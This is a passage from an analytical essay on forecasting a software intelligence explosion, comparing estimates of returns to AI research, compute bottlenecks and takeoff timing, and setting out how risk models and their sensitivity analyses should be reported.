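| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 8 billion-fold | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 90,000-fold | 2.6 years |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 370-fold | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 13-fold | 9 months |

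Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve beyond physical limits. At an *r* of 1.05, software would have to become about 10²⁰ times as efficient before research ran ten times as fast, and it would probably reach those limits first. In practice, there would be little difference between an *r* just above 1 and one just below it.

The timing also depends on λ and β separately, and the data determine their ratio better than they determine either value. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. Tadepalli and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, take λ to be at most 1, because people who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. With λ at 1 and *r* still at 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17.

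### Why the estimates straddle 1

Researchers have estimated *r* mainly from the history of particular fields. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Daniel Eth and Davidson compared several fields in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) and gave only a range. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* separately for three fields in Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

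| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several | none | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | A third field | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

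Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, and the chess range is a 95% interval that Tadepalli calculated from a published standard error. Only the interval for language models, which starts at 1.07, is entirely above 1.

When research input and software efficiency both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Efficiency and research input have both grown quickly in recent years and at similar rates, so *r* is close to 1, but neither rate is well measured. If an estimate of *r* could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, its central value must be above 2 for the whole range to be above the threshold of 1.

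Estimating *r* is difficult partly because it requires deciding what counts as research input. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field. If they define the field too narrowly, they miss contributors from neighbouring fields, and if they define it too broadly, they include people who did not contribute. Either error affects the estimate of *r* if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed.

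Tadepalli collects figures that show how large this effect can be. Software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year on his central estimate. Staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, which gives an *r* of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would give an *r* of 4.4. The value falls to 0.8 when the input includes the compute that researchers use for experiments.

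The measure of software progress is just as uncertain. According to Chan and colleagues, existing estimates use training efficiency, although the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently AI runs after training. Training compute also grew quickly throughout the period, so some gains credited to software, such as those from transformers, may have depended on that growth. If so, *r* would be lower than the historical figure when hardware is fixed.

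Accounting for other omitted factors would raise *r*. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. They also treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, when even very many mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they recommend experiments as the best way to get better evidence.

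### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, objects to measuring all research labour in a single unit because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

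A software intelligence explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks more efficiently, but people still have to do the rest, which holds research back. If only capability improves, the same number of automated researchers is spread over more tasks. In the long run, the slower of the two improvements determines whether progress accelerates.

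Each condition requires a ratio of growth rates to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = *g*ₑ / *g*ᵣ

capability returns = (*k* × *s* × *g*ₕ) / [(1 − σ) × *g*ᵣ]

The table defines the six inputs. Growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factor, so 0.69 means doubling every year.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *g*ₑ, growth in efficiency on a fixed task | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
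| *g*ᵣ, growth in research labour | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| *g*ₕ, growth in METR's time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| *s*, share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| *k*, how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, how easily one research task replaces another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

Tadepalli bases the capability ratio on time horizons because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has rated 378 categories of its own research work but publishes only the totals. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. He multiplies by *s* to remove the part of horizon growth that came from more compute.

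The term 1 − σ is in the denominator because, as in Davidson's model, people can concentrate on whatever AI cannot yet do. The higher σ is, the more this helps research and the easier it is to meet the capability condition.

At the central values, the efficiency returns are 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the capability returns are 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). The median capability return across the simulation is lower, at 2.01, because the ranges for *k* and σ extend further below their central values than above them.

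The estimate of *k* is based on little data. METR's human testers had timed 96 of the relevant tasks, and only 15 of those took longer than four hours. Fitting the curve only to tasks longer than one hour lowers *k* from 1.31 to 0.52, which reduces the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero while keeping *k* at its central value also reduces them to about 1.4. Making both changes reduces them to about 0.5. The condition therefore fails only when both inputs are low, and changing one input at a time would not have shown this.

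### What decides the outcome in the simulation

Tadepalli drew values for the six inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and he counts those draws as explosions. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency had the lower returns of the two in 80% of draws.

He then calculated each input's first-order index, the share of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome that the input explains on its own. The index is 45% for efficiency progress, 11% for growth in research labour, 2% each for the tail index *k* and the substitution parameter σ, 1% for the software share, and roughly zero for horizon growth. Knowing every input except efficiency progress would remove 24% of the variance.

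Efficiency progress alone and the other five inputs jointly therefore account for 69%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. Adding this to the 45% from efficiency progress alone gives efficiency a total index of 76%. The growth of research labour, for example, matters a great deal in the middle of the efficiency range and hardly at all near its ends. If efficiency grows at 0.92 a year, the efficiency condition holds when research labour grows more slowly than that and fails when it grows faster. At every rate of labour growth in the range, the condition holds if efficiency grows at 2.0 and fails if it grows at 0.5.

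Horizon growth strongly affects the AI Futures Model's dates, but it explains almost none of the variance here. In the simulation, capability usually improves fast enough that a somewhat faster or slower horizon trend rarely changes whether AI research can speed itself up. Even METR's slowest trend, a doubling every 196 days, gives capability returns of about 2.3 with the other inputs at their central values.

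Tadepalli derives the uncertainty about efficiency progress from four studies, which estimate yearly growth rates of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. He gives half the weight to the 1.17 estimate, which is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on science questions. It measures the right kind of efficiency, but it relies on a small number of open models over less than two years. The 0.09 estimate counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, so it excludes gains that grow with compute, such as those from transformers.

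The choice of weights determines which side of the threshold the central estimate falls on. Weighting the four studies equally would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.92 and the share of draws meeting the efficiency condition from 56% to about 42%. Leaving out the study with the lowest estimate would raise the returns to 1.26.

Combining the studies into one bell curve also understates how much they disagree. The lowest estimate, 0.09, is far outside the curve's 95% range, so the simulation almost never uses a value that low. If the program instead picked one of the four studies for each draw, using his weights, about a sixth of the draws would have almost no chance of meeting the efficiency condition. The share meeting it would still be about 57%, because draws based on the other studies would succeed more often. A modest change in the weights has a larger effect, moving the share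 by 14 percentage points.

The 49% is a share of Monte Carlo runs, not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli thinks the data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability, even if the model is right. The 49% also depends on a sharp cutoff, with an *r* of 1.01 counted as an explosion and an *r* of 0.99 as none. Raising the threshold for efficiency returns to 1.2 would reduce the share of draws that exceed it from 56% to about 40%.

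### The compute needed for experiments

The main factor missing from Tadepalli's model is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of experiments. Whether this limit would stop an acceleration depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to measure how easily one can replace the other. An elasticity below 1 corresponds to a negative ρ in Davidson's model and means that the scarce input limits output. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

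*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when all research compute was counted, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when compute was measured by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the largest training runs. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense here, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

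This choice strongly affects the estimated limit on how much AI labour can speed up research. In Davidson's CES formula, if labour and experiment compute have equal weight and compute is fixed, unlimited AI labour can speed up research by at most 2^[σ/(1 − σ)] times, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs.

| Elasticity | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
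| 0.61 | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the case in the third row, which is also the top of GATE's range. In that case, even unlimited superintelligent AI would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Progress could still accelerate dramatically before reaching that cap, but not before reaching a cap of three. The essay also quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

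A commenter argued that the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either halting research, as should have happened if the elasticity were low. Davidson accepted this as a reason to expect a looser cap. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the scale of the largest models, because those have become more expensive as the models have grown.

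Eth and Davidson suggest in their Forethought paper that better algorithms could get around the shortage by letting the same chips run more and more experiments. Past improvements in algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need. Chan and colleagues point out that this does not help if useful experiments have to match the scale of the largest training runs, because better algorithms make those runs more effective too, and the experiments then have to grow by the same proportion. They also note that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments to large models, and might learn to do it better. Nobody has shown how large experiments need to be to be useful.

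Tadepalli's sensitivity indices cannot settle this, because they divide up only the variance his model produces. As an invented example, if there were a 50% chance that a shortage of experiments rules out an explosion, whatever the six inputs, adding this to his model would cut the share of explosions from 49% to about 25%. The new input would have an index of 32%, and the index for efficiency progress would fall from 45% to 15%. Finding out how many experiments AI research needs would then rank above measuring efficiency, his first priority for research.

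He lists other omissions. In his model, AI never automates every research task, so the model does not apply to a company that has fully automated its research. The model also treats superhuman research taste, which drives the later stages of the AI Futures Model, only as greater efficiency on tasks AI can already do.

### An explosion with no average date

Even if *r* is certain to be above 1, uncertainty about its exact value can make the average wait for an explosion infinite. Li, Gao and colleagues prove this in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) for a version of Chan and colleagues' equation in which improvements arrive at random times. In their model, an explosion means software efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. They treat this as a property of the equation and do not claim it will happen.

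Let ε = λ − β, and let *g* be the present growth rate of software efficiency. Without randomness, the wait until the explosion is

*T* = 1 / (ε*g*)

The closer *r* is to 1, the closer ε is to zero and the longer the wait. Suppose *g* is 1 per year and ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The wait then has a 10% chance of exceeding ten years (when ε is below 0.1), a 1% chance of exceeding 100 years, and a 0.1% chance of exceeding 1,000 years. Waits between 10 and 100 years add about 2.3 years to the average, and each later tenfold band (100 to 1,000 years, and so on) adds the same amount. There are infinitely many bands, so the average is infinite.

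The same happens whenever *r* could be just above 1, which most of the published ranges allow. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision. A distribution with that interval gives a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

A forecaster can still report the median wait or the chance of an explosion by a given year, but an average would depend almost entirely on the longest wait the forecaster allowed. In this example, raising that limit from ten years to 100 would add about 20 months to the average, and raising it to 1,000 years would add another 20.

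The random timing of discoveries has a milder effect. If *r* is known to be 1.39 and each improvement doubles efficiency, the wait averages 19 months and is between about 10 and 32 months in nine cases out of ten.

Li and colleagues make a small change to the equation, adding a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. They prove that this removes the explosion, because software efficiency then stays finite at every date, however high *r* is. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and an *r* of 1.39, the logarithm of software efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had improved 100-fold would have improved 10,000-fold 6.4 months later, and 100 million-fold after another 6.4 months.

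Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one trip round the loop takes. He shows that growth to infinity requires this time to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is hard to imagine while training runs take three months or more. He also finds that whether efficiency becomes infinite depends on the equation's exact form. If the rate of progress is proportional to *A* log *A* instead of a power of *A*, growth is faster than exponential but efficiency never becomes infinite. A sensitivity analysis that varies only λ and β would not reveal either result.

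### The strength of the loop in 2026

The estimates of *r* describe a future in which AI does all AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues examine today's partial automation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026). They ask whether AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating when human labour and training compute stop growing. Two of the nine economists work with METR, which describes the paper as a series of simple models of how AI might speed up AI research (METR, 2026).

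Chan and colleagues find that the productivity gains from automation are still below this threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. A better estimate would require data on how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. The companies have most of this data but publish little of it.

The figures that companies publish measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. Anthropic reported that the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI counted 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's figure does not measure effective research labour or *r*. AI could do most of a company's work and still add little to its progress if the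 remaining work held research back.

Watching for acceleration may not give much warning either. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement arrive, knows the original pace, and must tell steady progress from one particular rate of acceleration with at most a 5% chance of error. If each improvement doubles efficiency and *r* is 1.39, their approximation implies the observer needs about eight improvements. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, those would take almost 17 months on average, leaving about two months before the model's explosion.

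## How to report an estimate that depends on its inputs

Someone who reads that the risk from AI is 5%, or that AI will automate coding in 2028, has to decide how much to change their view. Luke Muehlhauser wrote the guide *Reasoning Transparency* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) to make that decision easier. He asks writers to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, show which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and why.

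A writer can support a claim with a careful reading of a study, a quick skim, or even an impression from conversations, as long as they say which. Muehlhauser once published cost estimates for sleep research with a note that they came from vague memories and could be wrong by a factor of ten. He does not expect most analysts to match the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose review of one malaria charity has 125 endnotes.

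A model's equations can hide judgements, so the model needs further checks. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) recommends sensitivity auditing, which extends sensitivity analysis to the whole modelling process, including the modeller's motives and unstated assumptions. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) gives seven rules for it. Auditors should ask whether the model clarifies or obscures the issue, look for hidden assumptions, check whether the modeller has narrowed the input ranges to get a usable answer, and ask whether the model addresses the right question. Modellers should find the sensitive assumptions before their critics do, let others reproduce the results, and analyse the whole chain of reasoning at once.

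One of their examples is a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Auditors found 35 assumptions behind it, and the most influential ones tended to have the weakest support. The assumption that the lines' electromagnetic fields cause leukaemia at all was first on the list. The ministry that commissioned the estimate had asked for a figure that took this causal link as given, so anyone who quotes the figure without saying so presents the link as a finding.

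In their 2017 review, Saltelli and colleagues found that about a third of the highly cited papers they read still changed one input at a time. They suggest that researchers do this because it makes it obvious which input caused a change, whereas changing all the inputs together is more likely to crash the model or reveal a bug, and may show a wider spread of results than the client wants to see. Medical researchers often use Monte Carlo simulation to find the spread, then draw a tornado chart to rank the inputs. They could rank the inputs better by plotting the result against each input, using the simulation runs they already have.

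### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk is conditional on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for a mistake in the argument. Let *C* be the catastrophe and *S* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*C*) = P(*S*) × P(*C* | *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(*C* | not *S*)

The calculation gives only P(*C* | *S*), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose this risk is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk would be 0.1% if it were flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10⁻⁶, so the total risk is about a thousand times the calculated risk.

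Ord and colleagues apply this to a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 0.01% chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The collider had run for five years before other researchers noticed a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody knew that during those five years.

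For a risk of 10%, Ord and colleagues expect the correction for a possibly flawed argument to be negligible. That holds if serious flaws are rare, but the arguments behind forecasts of transformative AI are much less tested than calculations in physics. If there is a 10% chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-stage argument is wrong, and the probability of transformative AI by 2043 would be 20% in that case, their estimate rises from 0.4% to 2.4%, about six times as high. The same assumptions would raise Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk of catastrophe only to 6.5%, and would lower an estimate of 95% to 87.5%.

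Nobody can measure P(*C* | not *S*), but a rival model or an outside view can give a rough value. The weighted average in the Analytica version of Carlsmith's argument has the same form as this equation.

Ord and colleagues also divide soundness into three parts:

P(*S*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Yudkowsky rejected the theory behind Cotra's anchors, a critic who edited Davidson's code questioned his model, and titotal found a calculation error in the AI 2027 timelines model. Independent replication is good at catching calculation errors, but to guard against a mistaken theory, forecasters need an argument that does not rely on it.

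### Where the inputs come from

A report should show how the modeller obtained each input. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does this in a table that separates assumptions, values taken from another group's scenario, and values fitted to make the model reach a target. The table below extends the idea to some of the models in earlier sections.

| Source of the input | Example | What readers also need |
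|---|---|---|
| Measured | METR's doubling time for time horizons | The data included and the margin of error |
| Elicited | The stage probabilities in Bates's survey | Who answered, and the exact questions |
| Guessed | Kwa's ranges for his eight-parameter model | The reason for each end of the range |
| Borrowed | Davidson's compute requirement, from Cotra | The original source, to reveal shared errors |
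| Fitted | The value of a head start in Gan's model | The target that determined it |
| Imposed | The 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model | A warning that the model cannot confirm it |

A measured input can still have the wrong range. Engineers assessing a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Traces of chlorine from atomic bomb tests later showed that the water moved at about three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. According to the 2012 paper by Saltelli and colleagues, the model had treated the rock as uniform when the rock had cracks. A sensitivity analysis within the original range could not have revealed the error.

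The report should also give the shape of each distribution and any correlations between the inputs. If two borrowers each have a 5% chance of default, the chance that both default is 0.25% if they are independent and 5% if they always default together. The answer can therefore change twentyfold depending on a correlation that the two 5% figures don't include. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula that estimated how often two borrowers would default together, using data from a short period of rising house prices, when joint defaults were rare.

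Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies. They recommend building the causal scenario first, then estimating its steps together. They also recommend gathering expert judgements through structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for questioning experts that includes checking how accurate their probabilities are. They object to treating an AI system's test scores as a measure of risk, because the scores show what the system can do, but not who would use that ability, against whom, or how much harm would follow. A risk model still has to estimate those.

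### What to report about the result

A report should give both the mean and the median, because a mean far above the median shows that a minority of bad cases accounts for most of the risk. For arrival dates, it should also give the share of runs that never reach the milestone.

A report that ranks inputs should state which result the ranking applies to, since Davidson's ranking for the length of takeoff would not hold for the date of full automation. The 2012 paper advises modellers to make the choice of scenario an input instead of repeating the analysis for each scenario, and they can do the same with the choice between rival sets of equations. Each run first picks a set of equations and then draws input values for it, so the choice of equations gets its own sensitivity index. That index depends on how often the program picks each set, so the report has to state those weights.

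Readers also need the input values at which the conclusion changes. In Tadepalli's model of a software intelligence explosion, the efficiency condition fails if efficiency growth is about 7% below its central value. The plausible range extends to less than half the central value, so the central estimate does little to settle whether the condition holds. Reporting where a conclusion changes would matter even more under an arrangement Touzet and colleagues describe, in which AI developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with fixed limits.

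Finally, the report should keep the model's output separate from the author's overall judgement. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, for example, publish the date their model gives beside their own forecast and explain the difference. If they published only their own forecast, which adjusts for factors the model omits, a critic who found an error in the model could not tell how far the forecast should move, and a reader might adjust for the same factors again.

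### A result that the model could not change

Gan's model of three AI companies racing through takeoff shows why these distinctions matter. Takeoff here runs from an automated coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, it lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule required every company to devote the same share of its computing power to research, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

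Gan took the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and scaled the model's hazard to match, so it is not a finding. To test a slower takeoff of 36 months, Gan refitted the model so that racing companies would again put half of their compute into research. This refit also fixed the risk at 75%.

Gan also reports what happens when the contest sensitivity stays fixed. This input determines how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning the market.

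| Takeoff at full speed | Racing risk, sensitivity refitted | Racing risk, sensitivity fixed | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | no fit possible | 77% | 9.8% |
| 12 months | no fit possible | 79% | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 75% | 70% | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 75% | 66% | 3.8% |

The second column can't be used to test the 75% figure. The third is more informative, but in every row Gan still sets the risk at 75% for companies that put half of their compute into research, so the figures differ only because the companies choose a different share. The assumed size of the prize matters more. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value, with the contest sensitivity fixed, cuts the racing risk from 75% to 49%.

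Gan also runs the model with an imposed risk of 25%, which gives a risk of 25% under racing and 3.8% under a common rule. The racing risk therefore follows the input, but a common rule is much safer than racing in all of these cases. That comparison still depends on the model's structure, in which extra time allows safety research to reduce the danger.

Some of Gan's other checks leave every number unchanged. For example, changing how much safety knowledge a company gains from extra spending has no effect, because the model holds safety spending fixed and refits the productivity of safety research. Such a check doesn't show that a result is robust, because it could not have changed the result.

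Gan also shows that the estimate depends on the order in which the analysis removes two causes of racing, not just on input values. Companies race partly to win the market and partly because each bears only a third of the danger it creates. Removing the contest for the market first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the other cause closes only 39%, because the two causes reinforce each other. Gan reports both figures and their average, 65%. With an imposed risk of 25%, the average falls to 44%, so the contest no longer explains most of the gap.

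### The two-factor example as a model report

The earlier example multiplied the chance that someone builds a dangerous system by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. With central values of 0.5 and 0.1, the risk was 5%. The report below is for an imaginary funder who would act if the risk were at least 10%. Its sources and the second route are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model result | Mean 6%, median 4%; 90% of draws lie between 0.6% and 20% |
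| Chance that someone builds the system | 0.4 to 0.6, spread evenly; from a survey of forecasters |
| Chance that it then causes a catastrophe | 0.01 to 0.5, spread evenly over orders of magnitude; the author's guess |
| Correlation | None in the model; if both inputs rise and fall together, the mean is 7% |
| Most influential input | The second, which explains 97% of the variance on its own |
| Values that bring the mean to 10% | An average of 0.20 for the second input, instead of 0.13; or 0.80 for the first, which is outside its range |
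| Another distribution | With the second input spread evenly between its limits, the mean is 13% |
| Rival structure | With a 5% chance of catastrophe by another route if nobody builds the system, the mean is 9% |
| Author's overall judgement | 11%, giving equal weight to the two distributions and to the two structures |

Reporting only "5%" would have left out information that matters to the funder's decision. The model's mean is below the funder's limit but the author's judgement is above it, and the difference comes mostly from the shape of the distribution for a guessed input. More research on whether anyone will build the system would hardly help the funder, but better evidence on what happens after it is built could settle the decision.

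### Whether to publish a number at all

Some critics would rather not put numbers on such uncertain events. Saltelli and colleagues (2012) warn against "the hubris of quantification at all cost" and against results with more digits than their uncertainty justifies. They argue that in policy questions, the uncertainties nobody can quantify may be larger than the ones in the model. One of them had earlier observed that environmental figures lose their caveats once they leave the field that produced them.

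Gan's 75% could easily lose its caveats this way. If someone cited both Gan's paper and the AI Futures Project's worked example as evidence of a 75% risk, one judgement would look like two independent estimates.

Published numbers may also anchor people's estimates, keeping them close to a figure they have already seen. If forecasters read Carlsmith's 5% before estimating the risk themselves, their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it appears. Asking people to write down their own estimate first would reduce this problem, but most readers see the published figure before they have thought about the question.

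The main reply, which the AI Futures Project gave to titotal, is that people cannot avoid making decisions that depend on such estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgement, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

Muehlhauser points out that readers interpret terms like "plausible" differently, so a writer who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" leaves each reader to supply a number. A writer can instead give a probability and state how firm it is. Open Philanthropy once put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10% "with moderate robustness" and at least 1% "with high robustness". Giving both figures conveys more than either alone and does not suggest false precision.

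Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios rather than planning around a single estimate. Governments, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. Planners can also decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. With these methods they depend less on an exact number, though they still need rough probabilities to divide a limited budget between scenarios.

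The reply justifies publishing rough probabilities, but not every model's central figure. The 2012 paper quotes the economist Edward Leamer's test, under which a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. When credible inputs would support different decisions, the modeller should start with the range of answers and the input that affects it most.
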